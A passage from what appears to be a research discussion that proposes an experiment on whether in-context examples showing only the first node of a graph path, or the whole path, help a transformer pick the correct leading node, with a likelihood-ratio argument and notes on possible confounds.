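To test that, one could give a model several solved graphs followed by a new one and vary only the solutions. Each solution would give either the leading node alone or the whole arm from start to target. A control version would show whole arms chosen without regard to the target, so that guessing was the best rule. All three versions would ask for the leading node of the new graph without any written reasoning. The arms would have to be short enough that the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise every version would be at chance.

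The examples in the first two versions are much less ambiguous than they may look. A rule that picks an arm at random and follows its edges gives the correct leading node a probability of only $1/d$, whereas the intended rule gives it a probability of 1. After $K$ solved graphs, the evidence therefore favors the intended rule by a factor of

$$d^K$$

With five arms, three examples already favor this rule over guessing by 125 to 1. A model that can trace an arm backwards and gives the rule some prior probability should use it after a few examples, unless its prior very strongly favors guessing.

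The whole arm also can't absorb supervision in a prompt as it does during training, because a prompt has no loss and the weights stay fixed. Even if the model predicts every later node of a solved example perfectly, it still has the full example when it reaches the new graph. It can read the example from either end, so it can still use the later nodes as evidence of how the target determines the arm.

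The lookup could still do harm in other ways. If training never taught the model to trace arms internally, the examples may not be able to teach it, but that harm would come from training rather than from the prompt. Whole arms also make the prompt longer, and their many easy steps could draw attention away from the one choice that matters.

Some researchers argue that transformers learn in context by carrying out something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, though Niu and colleagues note that others dispute this. More speculatively, if a model did this with an internal loss that covered every answer token, the easy nodes might dominate that loss too. The model would then do worse with prompts that show whole arms than with prompts that show only the leading nodes. To separate this effect from distraction by the extra tokens, an experimenter could pad the shorter solutions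 to the same length with irrelevant tokens.
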